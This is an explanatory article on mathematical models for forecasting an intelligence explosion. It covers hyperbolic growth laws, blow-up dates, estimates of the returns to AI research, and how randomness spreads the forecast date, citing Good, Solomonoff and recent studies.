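# How accelerating progress near a singularity affects near-term forecasts of an intelligence explosion

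## What is being forecast, and why acceleration matters to the date

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress speeds up many times over. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as years of advances squeezed into months or less. It has not happened, and researchers disagree about whether it will. Those who try to date it often use mathematical models in which each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last. In many such models, capability becomes infinite at a definite date, called the blow-up date, and most of the time before then is spent in the slow stretch at the start. People can measure that slow stretch today, so present conditions may determine the date, whatever happens near the end.

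### Good's argument, and two meanings of "singularity"

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good expected such machines to design all later machines, though he declined to guess on what principles. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

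The philosopher David Chalmers later set this out as numbered premises in *The Singularity* (2010): human-level AI arrives first, AI beyond the most intelligent human follows "soon after", and AI far beyond that follows soon after again, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. Any forecast date depends on how soon "soon after" is, and Good's reasoning about design implies that AI would improve but not how quickly. Chalmers proposed "within decades" as a cautious reading and thought "within years" would not be unreasonable.

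Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, as the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge records in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge himself expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Both men expected an explosion because of the feedback loop, but neither derived his date from it.

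Other models try to derive the date from the acceleration itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an early one, Ray Solomonoff's from 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over designing faster computers. After the first doubling, the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of four years.

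Solomonoff's fourth year is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a finite date at which a curve goes to infinity. Vinge instead used the word for a transformation of human life so deep that "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that people now use the term for any rapid take-off of AI, including growth that has no mathematical singularity.

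Either kind can occur without the other. Ord points out that a plain tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress, and the upheaval that comes with it, every year without changing the shape of the underlying curve. Conversely, if a machine's success rate on some narrow type of task reaches 100%, the average time it runs between mistakes goes to infinity, but this only means that it has stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity of intelligence to become infinite. Modellers typically take a blow-up date to mean that the model must stop being accurate some time before then.

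### Three shapes of growth

Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in how their doubling times change. Under linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Under exponential growth, it gains the same percentage every month, so the doubling time stays constant. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the quantity raised to a power greater than one. The percentage gain therefore rises as the quantity grows, and each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor.

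All three curves in the table start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of AI training. The hyperbolic column also uses their central estimates, under which each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

| Doubling | Linear (months) | Exponential (months) | Hyperbolic (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
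| 1st (1 to 2) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd (2 to 4) | 9 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 3rd (4 to 8) | 18 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 4th (8 to 16) | 36 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 10th (512 to 1,024) | 2,304 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| First ten together | 4,604 | 45 | 17.7 |
| All later ones together | no end | no end | 1.3 |

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity after 19.0 months. Its first four doublings, a sixteenfold gain, take about two thirds of that time, and going from a thousandfold gain to infinity takes less than six weeks. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through the same case in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* and show how much the date depends on the definition of "4.5 months". If it describes the pace at the starting instant rather than the actual length of the first doubling, then the first doubling takes 3.9 months and the curve reaches infinity after 16.7 months. They offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

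Chan and colleagues measure the time in this calculation from full automation of AI research, not from today. At that point, AI can do all of the research, so better AI directly means more research effort.

### What the curve measures

The growing quantity in these models is usually written as A. Modellers call it capability or technology, and Chan and colleagues call it "software quality". Ideally, A would cover both doing the same tasks with less computing power and doing tasks that earlier systems could not do, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. In practice, most modellers use efficiency because it feeds directly back into research. If AI software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers.

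Ord objects that this describes an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion, and leaves the growth of intelligence itself unmodelled. That growth is hard to model because researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, and even an agreed ranking of all AI systems would not settle what numbers to give them. Chess ratings illustrate the problem. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the standard Elo scale, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, and measured by strength the same programs have improved exponentially. So whether progress counts as accelerating can depend on the scale. Switching from a measure to its logarithm can turn superexponential growth (growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking) into slower growth, although Ord shows that switching between the two cannot create or remove a blow-up date.

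Efficiency may also be a poor stand-in for a more practical reason. If only the total amount of research labour matters, then some number of first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that implausible and models capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion then requires both to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone are limited by the tasks that only humans can do, while capability gains alone spread a fixed stock of chips over more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both above the required threshold of 1. Allowing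 for uncertainty in the inputs, an explosion follows in 49% of simulations. This is an estimate of whether an explosion happens under the model's assumptions, not when.

### From acceleration to a date

The argument that expected acceleration makes the date predictable has four steps.

1. AI progress accelerates towards the end, each doubling of capability taking less time than the one before.
2. So the last stages take little time, however large the gains in them.
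3. So nearly all the waiting lies before those stages.
4. So the date depends on conditions in the early stretch, which forecasters can observe now.

This works very well for the hyperbolic column of the table. If all a forecaster knows about progress beyond a thousandfold gain is that it is at least as fast as the curve, the date is uncertain by at most 1.3 months out of 19.

The second step needs more than acceleration, though. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues smoothly, the first doubling takes 3.7 months and the tenth only 0.6, yet there is no blow-up date, because the doubling times still add up to an unlimited total. A forecaster can estimate when such a curve will pass a chosen level, but the date depends on the level, and the dates for ever higher levels don't converge on a final date.

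In the fourth step, "conditions in the early stretch" include the present pace, how far along the curve AI already is, and how strongly its doubling time is shrinking. Pace is the easiest to measure. Detecting the shrinkage requires comparing one doubling with the next, and at the second doubling in the table the hyperbolic and exponential curves differ by only about one month. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

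Even someone who accepts all four steps can go on to either of two opposite conclusions.

One conclusion is that an explosion is coming soon and that forecasters can date it with confidence. The argument is that doubling times are already shrinking and the late stages hardly affect the date, so forecasters can find it by extending the series. The timelines model behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has shrinking doubling times of this kind. This conclusion requires a good estimate of how fast the doublings shorten, some reason to think the same law will hold through stages that nobody has seen, and a measure whose blow-up would amount to an explosion in the ordinary sense. Even then, the basic growth law gives a single date and, as Li and colleagues observe, no indication of its uncertainty.

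The other conclusion, that the next few years will look ordinary, requires a lower limit on the time remaining. Most of the gains in a hyperbola come at the very end, so near-term plans can leave them out only if there is evidence that the present is early in the curve. A run of ordinary years is weak evidence of that, because the years look ordinary until shortly before the end. They may also look ordinary only from outside. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It raises the possibility that AI research could speed up enormously inside companies with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate in the world. The participants did not agree on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off.

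The two conclusions agree about the shape of the curve but differ over where the present lies on it, which the four steps do not settle. Genewein and colleagues conclude more modestly that, with growth of this kind, errors in the inputs widen so quickly that a median prediction may be of little use for making decisions.

### Three different forecasts

People who say that an explosion is or isn't near may be talking about any of three things.

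A forecast of an intelligence explosion may be about when AI research becomes fully automated. Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over most of this work within a few years and say that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously". One reason is that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has by their estimate doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, AI would be completing projects that would take a person several months by mid-2028. They also cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI systems did on their own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI, as Toner and colleagues note, aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but this is a company goal more than a forecast.

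Or they may mean the explosion that would follow. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace about 17 months after full automation, assuming that the returns ratio r stays near its central estimates and no other bottleneck appears. This ratio compares the returns to research effort with the rate at which new ideas get harder to find, and it has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The estimates they rely on, for three subfields of AI research, centre on values from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three the 90% interval extends below 1, where progress would fade. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen without full automation if the share of tasks that humans keep shrinks fast enough, even though it never reaches zero.

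The third possibility is a forecast of the next one to three years, which depends on the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that full automation arrives in mid-2028 and the tenfold pace 17 months later. Seen from December 2026, the next year would contain neither event, but the next three years would contain both. If full automation instead arrived in mid-2030, with the same 17-month gap, the next three years would contain neither. The acceleration argument helps to estimate only the gap, not when full automation arrives.

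## Where the time goes when each doubling is shorter than the last

The gap between full automation and an explosion depends on how fast the doubling times shrink. In the 1985 example that Ord retells, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. Each doubling uses only half of the time left in a four-year period, so any number of doublings can fit within the four years.

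When Solomonoff wrote *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He expected the halving time to drop to two years once the artificial research community was as large as the human one. In his equations, the community grows each year by as much machine research capacity as the budget buys, and the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. The community then becomes infinite in a finite time on any budget above zero. This takes about 4.6 years if a year's spending would at first buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that budget and about 21.5 with a hundredth.

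Nearly all of the difference between the budgets arises early. The community first doubles after 0.9 years with the largest budget and after 15 years with the smallest. But growing from a hundred times its original size to infinity takes about six weeks on all three budgets. With a smaller budget, the community reaches the hundredfold mark later, when computing is cheaper, and the lower prices almost exactly offset the smaller budget. On the middle budget, the first three doublings take 5.3, 2.8 and 1.4 years, close to the halving pattern in Ord's version.

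Solomonoff called the infinity "a bit high" and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

### From the growth law to a date

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for the growth of technology. Li and colleagues give it in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ describes the returns to labour, so doubling E multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A doubles while labour stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A is divided by 2^β.

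Once AI does all of the research, labour grows in step with software quality. E is then equal to kA, where k is a constant, and the two powers of A merge into one:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β and c = k^λ

This is the hyperbolic growth law, and ε is the growth exponent. The central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each with a wide margin of error, so ε is 0.39. The returns ratio r = λ/β is about 1.39, and it is above 1 exactly when ε is above zero.

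Dividing the law by A gives the growth rate, g = cA^ε. Every doubling of A multiplies this rate by 2^ε, or about 1.31. If software is improving at 13.5% a month, it will be improving at 17.7% a month after one doubling and 23% a month after two.

Finding the blow-up date takes one more step. Divide both sides of the law by A^(1+ε). The right-hand side becomes the constant c, and the left-hand side becomes the rate of change of −A^(−ε)/ε. So A^(−ε) falls at a constant rate:

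A^(−ε) = A₀^(−ε) − εct

Here A₀ is the level at the start and t is the time since then. The larger A gets, the smaller A^(−ε) gets, and it is zero when A is infinite. A quantity that starts above zero and falls in a straight line must reach zero, and this one does so at

T* = A₀^(−ε) / (εc) = 1/(εg)

where g is the growth rate at the start. Any moment can serve as the start, so the time left is always 1 divided by ε times the current growth rate. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, a first doubling of 4.5 months corresponds to a starting growth rate of 13.5% a month, and 1/(0.39 × 0.135) is 19.0 months.

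For every positive ε, the formula makes the growth rate inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up date. The rate has doubled when half of the wait is over, and it is ten times its starting value when a tenth remains. The tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate therefore arrives after 17.1 months, nine tenths of the way to the blow-up date. By then software is about 370 times better than at the start, between the eighth and ninth doublings. Counting nine whole doublings gives 17.3 months.

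The level of A does not appear in 1/(εg), so a forecaster can calculate the date without deciding how intelligent the starting system is or what units to measure it in. Replacing A with a power of A doesn't change the date either. A researcher who tracks A² instead of A sees a growth rate twice as high and an exponent half as large, and the two changes cancel. This partly answers the worry that measures of capability are arbitrary, but only for measures that are powers of one another, and it doesn't show that any of them measures what matters.

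### Adding up the doublings

The solution also gives the time needed for any chosen amount of improvement. An M-fold improvement takes

t(M) = T* × (1 − M^(−ε))

and leaves T* × M^(−ε) still to go. Each doubling therefore cuts the time left to 2^(−ε) of what it was before, and each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last one. For ε = 0.39 this factor is 0.763.

The doubling times form a geometric series. If the first doubling takes time d and the factor is q, the total is

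S = d + dq + dq² + dq³ + …

Multiplying S by q gives the same list without its first term, so S − qS = d, and S = d/(1 − q). With a first doubling of 4.5 months, S is 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or 19.0 months again. In the 1985 example, ε = 1, so q is one half and the total is twice the first doubling. Solomonoff's own equations approach this case as the community grows.

| Improvement in software | Hyperbolic growth (months) | Time left to the blow-up date (months) | Exponential growth (months) |
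|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.5 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| 4-fold | 7.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| 10-fold | 11.3 | 7.7 | 14.9 |
| 100-fold | 15.8 | 3.2 | 29.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 17.7 | 1.3 | 44.8 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 18.9 | 0.1 | 89.7 |
| Infinite | 19.0 | 0 | never |

Half of the 19 months has passed after about 2.6 doublings, when software is only six times better than at the start. In general, the halfway point comes after 1/ε doublings, so a smaller exponent means more doublings before it. Getting halfway takes one doubling with ε = 1 and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, with ε = 0.1.

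Early on, the hyperbola also looks much like ordinary exponential growth. Six months after full automation, software would be 2.6 times better on the hyperbola and 2.5 times better on the exponential curve. At 12 months the figures are 13 and 6, and at 15 months they are 54 and 10.

### Why the finishing line hardly matters

Forecasters often disagree about how much improvement would count as an intelligence explosion. This disagreement affects the forecast date much more if growth is exponential than if it is hyperbolic. In the table's exponential column, a thousandfold improvement takes 45 months and a millionfold improvement takes 90, because each factor of a thousand takes the same time. Under hyperbolic growth, the millionfold improvement comes about 1.2 months after the thousandfold one.

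Ord explains the difference with an integral that works for any law of the form dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), and the time to reach a given level is the sum of these small times. Under exponential growth, f(A) is proportional to A, so each further factor of a thousand takes the same amount of time. Under the hyperbolic law, f(A) rises enough faster than A that all the gains beyond a high level together take only a short time. The date of a thousandfold improvement doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, but a forecast of a millionfold improvement needs the law to hold through a twentieth doubling. That doubling would take about 19 hours, and research cycles may not be able to get that short.

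So the central argument holds so far. The exact threshold makes little difference to the date, provided that the hyperbolic law applies, ε is near 0.39, and the threshold is far up the curve.

If the exponent were half as large and the first doubling still took 4.5 months, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold improvement would take 6.8 months instead of 1.2.

The threshold can still matter when growth reaches infinity at a finite date, and how much it matters depends on the form of the growth law. In one of Ord's examples, dA/dt is proportional to A times the square of log A. This curve reaches infinity at a finite date, but less of its growth comes in the final moments than on the hyperbola. The time left is proportional to 1/log A, so going from a level of a thousand to a million takes half of the remaining time, and going on to a trillion takes half of the rest. On the hyperbola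 with ε = 0.39, the step from a thousand to a million takes 93% of the remaining time.

For thresholds near the start, the forecast depends on exactly where the threshold lies, as ordinary extrapolations do. Suppose two forecasters agree on the law, but one thinks a fourfold improvement in software would be enough to transform AI research and the other thinks it would take a sixteenfold improvement. Their dates are 7.9 and 12.6 months after full automation. If they disagreed instead between a thousandfold and a four-thousandfold improvement, their dates would be only 16 days apart. Acceleration has little time to act before a threshold one or two doublings away, so the forecast is close to an ordinary extrapolation of the present pace.

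This limits the argument's use in near-term forecasts, because the thresholds people care about in the next year or two may well be close to current capabilities. An AI system that can run a whole research project without help, or one that finds security flaws faster than people can repair them, may be only a few doublings beyond current systems. Forecasters can learn almost nothing from the shape of the curve near infinity about when such a system will arrive.

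The steepness that makes the forecast date insensitive to the chosen level of improvement also makes the level on any given day extremely sensitive to the blow-up date. On the central estimates, software is a thousand times better 17.7 months after full automation. If the blow-up came one month later than expected, software would be about 230 times better at that point, and if it came one month earlier, about 48,000 times better. A forecaster could be right about the blow-up date to within a few weeks and still have no useful idea of what AI would be able to do on a particular day near the end. That accuracy may not be enough for someone who has to prepare for a specific capability by a specific day.

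### What the law does not determine

The 19 months start only once the law applies, and in Solomonoff's forecast most of the time passes before then. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion dollars. At the existing rate of progress, that price would take about 40 years to fall to 100 million dollars, and only then would his equations apply. With spending of ten million dollars a year, they would reach infinity 11 years later. A plain exponential trend in hardware prices accounted for about four fifths of the 51 years.

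An error in that first part could easily outweigh everything in the second. In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff wrote that his estimate of the hardware cost might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. With costs halving every four years, that would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. He added that he had probably overestimated the size of machine needed by at least as much, which would make the start earlier. The two corrections may cancel out, but the mathematics of acceleration doesn't guarantee it.

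*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) separates the two periods. In the model, human engineers improve AI at a constant exponential rate until it matches them. AI then does the engineering, and growth follows the hyperbolic law with ε = 1. Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance and assumes it doubles every 18 months, a growth rate of 46% a year. If the human brain is a hundred times more powerful than the best computers, the exponential period lasts about 10 years. The hyperbolic period lasts 1/0.46, or about 2.2 years.

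In this model, every tenfold change in the comparison between brains and computers moves the predicted date of the singularity by about five years. Kendiukhov finds this reassuring because even a very large error in the comparison causes only a moderate error in the date, and concludes that a singularity is very probable within decades or centuries if the assumptions are right. This reasoning is fair over that timescale but helps little with a near-term forecast, because five years is more than twice the length of the whole hyperbolic period. The estimates of brain performance that Kendiukhov cites range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, and the best computers of the time reached about 10^17. With the highest estimate, the exponential period would last 40 years instead of 10, and with the lowest it would already be over.

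Forecasters in late 2026 can observe how much research AI is already doing, which is much more direct evidence about the start than hardware prices are. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR into how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Davidson treats the findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he had thought, and as moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Forecasters still have to estimate the exponent separately, because it can't be inferred from a near start and doesn't affect when the start comes.

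The initial growth rate is also uncertain. The 4.5-month figure describes how fast software is improving now, but g in the formula is the growth rate when the law begins to apply. Chan and colleagues expect full automation to add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who work on frontier AI today. If that influx, or partial automation in the years before it, doubled the initial growth rate, every doubling would take half as long, and the blow-up would come 9.5 months after full automation instead of 19. Even a much smaller error matters more than the choice of threshold. If the first doubling took 5 months instead of 4.5, the blow-up would come 2.1 months later, a shift nearly twice the gap between a thousandfold and a millionfold improvement.

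Such a doubling of the pace may already be under way. Under its safety policy, Anthropic treats AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the METR report as showing that Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

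Under the hyperbolic law, a doubled growth rate means that half of the original wait has passed, but only if the law's feedback loop caused the whole increase and continues with the same exponent. While people still do part of the work, the pace can also rise because AI takes over more of their tasks. That source of acceleration runs out when no tasks are left. A doubling caused this way would raise g, and so shorten the wait after full automation, but it wouldn't show that half of any wait was over.

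Forecasters also can't infer the exponent from the present growth rate. Kendiukhov points out that any assumed relationship between the engineer's intelligence and the speed of progress can be made to match today's exponential trend by choosing the right constant. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the blow-up comes 19 months after full automation if ε is 0.39, almost 36 months after if ε is half as large, and never if ε is zero.

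## How the exponent and chance spread out the date

Forecasters can't infer the growth exponent ε from the present growth rate, so they have to estimate it from studies of how research effort turns into progress. Those studies are consistent with a wide range of values, and a small change in ε can move the blow-up date by years. Even if forecasters knew ε exactly, the date would still be uncertain because the timing of discoveries depends partly on luck.

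### From research returns to the exponent

In the growth law, λ stands for the returns to research effort and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists often expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a survey of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to effort.

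Under full automation, better software both enlarges the workforce and uses up the easier ideas, and ε = λ − β is the net effect. Because r = λ/β, there are two other ways to write it:

ε = β(r − 1) = λ(1 − 1/r)

The returns ratio r therefore determines whether growth accelerates, but not how soon it reaches infinity. Forecasting the date also requires λ or β. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, doubling the workforce would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6. Ho and Whitfill regard a λ above 1 as unrealistic. They explain that the data are too limited to determine the two exponents separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

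Forecasters who agree on r could still disagree about the blow-up date by two and a half years if they assume different values of λ. If software's doubling time is 4.5 months at the starting instant, as Li and colleagues assume, software initially improves at 15.4% a month and the central blow-up date is 16.7 months after full automation. If r stays at its central value of 1.386 but λ is 1, ε falls from 0.39 to 0.28 and the blow-up comes after 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it comes after 47 months.

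### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can observe fully automated research yet, so the estimates come from research by humans. They use a property of the growth law that Erdil and colleagues describe. Suppose that research effort and software quality have both been growing at steady percentage rates. The growth in effort pushes the pace of progress up in proportion to λ, and the growing difficulty of new ideas pulls it down in proportion to β. The pace stays steady only if the two cancel:

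λ × (growth rate of effort) = β × (growth rate of software)

r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. The calculation needs only an average growth rate for each, which is the only data available for most fields.

In an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill apply this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measure effort by counting the papers published in each field, using the open catalogue OpenAlex. For software, they use earlier estimates of how fast efficiency improved. They then use Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of plausible values and uses the data to narrow it, but they have too little data to narrow it far. Chan and colleagues report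 90% intervals for r of 0.727 to 2.094 in one field and 0.38 to 2.71 in another. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

Counting language papers misses some of the research effort, such as the work in computer vision to which the "residual connections" common in language models owe much. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure of effort, which combines OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. By their figures, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency roughly threefold. They give computing two thirds of the weight because that is about its share of research spending. With that weighting, software efficiency doubled 0.96 times for each doubling of the combined inputs, so their estimate of r is just below 1.

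This result depends heavily on how fast software efficiency has been improving. A threefold gain each year means that efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. If it instead doubled every 4.5 months, the starting pace that Chan and colleagues use, the same division would give an r of 1.6. An error in measuring this rate therefore affects the forecast date twice, through the starting pace and through r.

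The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each new version improves and record the tests they run on proposed changes. From these data, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Its median estimates for four other areas of software, including computer vision, are above 1, but not significantly so. Epoch AI gives these less weight than the Stockfish estimate because each uses "a single data point" for output. AI research may not resemble chess programming, and returns vary widely between fields. The same analysis estimates an r of only 0.25 to 0.32 for the US economy as a whole.

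Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from the same studies but arrives at higher values. Eth and Davidson rely most on computer vision, where Epoch AI's median was 1.4. They argue that this figure leaves out improvements developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and that it doesn't fully count new capabilities. Either omission could mean the true r is up to about twice as high, so their best guess is between 1 and 4. They then lower this range to between 0.5 and 2, because past software research had a growing supply of computing power for its experiments, which an explosion driven by software alone would lack.

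That last correction could be much larger. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one standard assumption about how labour and computing power combine, holding computing power fixed would cut r to a third of its value and put all their estimates below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the condition for an explosion changes sharply with how easily labour can replace computing power in research.

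More data of the same kind may not settle the matter. Erdil and colleagues report that researchers often can't find any measure of effort that fits the historical record significantly better than the assumption that effort makes no difference. Chan and colleagues also note that the existing estimates for AI are based on training efficiency, whereas the number of automated researchers depends most directly on the efficiency of running a trained system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the work of Erdil and colleagues and calls the evidence for hyperbolic growth "not conclusive", but still recommends preparing for it.

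Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure today's feedback loop, in which people still do part of the research. They track AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they roughly estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they find evidence that it is rising. Even if the figure is below 15% today, r could exceed 1 after full automation, because AI would then do all the work.

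### How far r moves the date

With β = 1.01 and software initially improving at 15.4% a month, different values of r give the following results, in months after full automation.

| r | ε | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Thousandfold improvement (months) | Blow-up date (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 70% | 12 | 13 |
| 1.386 | 0.39 | 76% | 16 | 17 |
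| 1.2 | 0.20 | 87% | 24 | 32 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 93% | 32 | 64 |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 97% | 38 | 129 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 45 | never |
| 0.727 | −0.28 | 121% | 135 | never |

The wait for the blow-up is inversely proportional to r − 1, so the same error in r shifts the date far more when r is close to 1. Lowering r from 2 to 1.9 delays the date by about three weeks, while lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 delays it by 32 months. Across the interval from 0.727 to 2.094, the wait ranges from just under six months to forever. Even the language-model interval, which excludes values below 1, gives a range of about three months to nearly eight years.

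Near r = 1, the times in the thousandfold column change much less than the blow-up dates. As r falls from 1.05 to 1, the blow-up date goes from almost 11 years away to never, but the time to a thousandfold improvement rises only from 38 months to 45. A curve with a distant singularity and a curve with none can look nearly the same for several years. Whether r is slightly above or below 1 therefore matters much less for near-term forecasts than one would expect from the mathematics of blow-up.

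An r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Forethought gives the example of software that is doubling every month when full automation arrives, with an r of 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress slows throughout, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

The dates in the table assume that r stays constant. Chan and colleagues expect it to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches computational and physical limits, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for feedback that accelerates progress for a while and then weakens. The effect on the dates depends on when r falls. If r stayed at 1.386 until software was a thousand times better, the first 15.5 months would match the table exactly, and only the last month or so before the blow-up date would be different. If r fell below 1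 after the second doubling, about seven months in, the explosion would stall near its beginning.

### When improvements arrive at random

The growth law treats progress as a smooth flow. Li and colleagues replace this with separate improvements that arrive at random, in what they call a Good process, after I. J. Good. In the simplest version, each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor. The average wait for the next improvement is inversely proportional to A^ε, so each improvement speeds up all the later ones. The chance of an improvement in the next day doesn't depend on how long researchers have already been waiting.

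Suppose each improvement doubles software quality. The average waits then follow the same geometric series as before, starting at 4.5 months and adding up to 19.0. But any wait may be much shorter or longer than its average, so 19 months is the mean of a distribution of blow-up dates. Even with this randomness, the blow-up is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise.

The width of the distribution depends on the size of the improvements. Every row of the next table uses an exponent of 0.39 and the same average starting pace.

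| Size of each improvement | Mean blow-up date (months) | 5% to 95% range (months) | Chance of blow-up within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically none |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

If progress consists of 1% improvements, it takes 70 of them to double software quality, and the lucky and unlucky waits largely cancel out. With tenfold improvements, the first wait alone averages 15 months, well over half of the mean total, so the later waits are too short to offset much of the luck in the first.

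Most of the uncertainty in the blow-up date comes from the early waits, for the same reason that most of the total time does. In the doubling case, the first wait contributes 42% of the variance, and the first four together contribute 88%. This partly supports the argument from acceleration, because luck in the late stages hardly affects the date. But it also weakens part of the argument, because the date depends mostly on the early stretch, which contains only a few events when improvements are large, and nobody can predict when each of them will happen.

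The ranges also extend further on the late side than on the early side, because a slow first improvement is enough to make the blow-up very late, while a very early blow-up requires a run of quick improvements. Later improvements may arrive quickly, but they can't make up for the initial delay. When improvements are doublings, the first has a 5% chance of taking more than 13.5 months, three times its average. When they are tenfold, the first has a 9% chance of taking more than three years.

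Real improvements vary in size, which makes the date harder to predict. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given average wait until the blow-up, the spread is smallest when all improvements are the same size. In the doubling case, the standard deviation is then 37% of the mean. It rises to 49% of the same mean under one distribution for which they solve the model exactly, where most improvements are small and a few are very large.

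Nobody knows which row of the table comes closest to AI research. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in the data. In the Stockfish record that Erdil and colleagues analyse, efficiency rises mostly through small gains but jumps in 2020, when the developers introduced neural-network methods. A forecaster who knew the exponent could date the blow-up to within a few months if progress after full automation came mainly through many small gains, but could be wrong by years if it depended on rare jumps.

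### Uncertainty that keeps pace with the process

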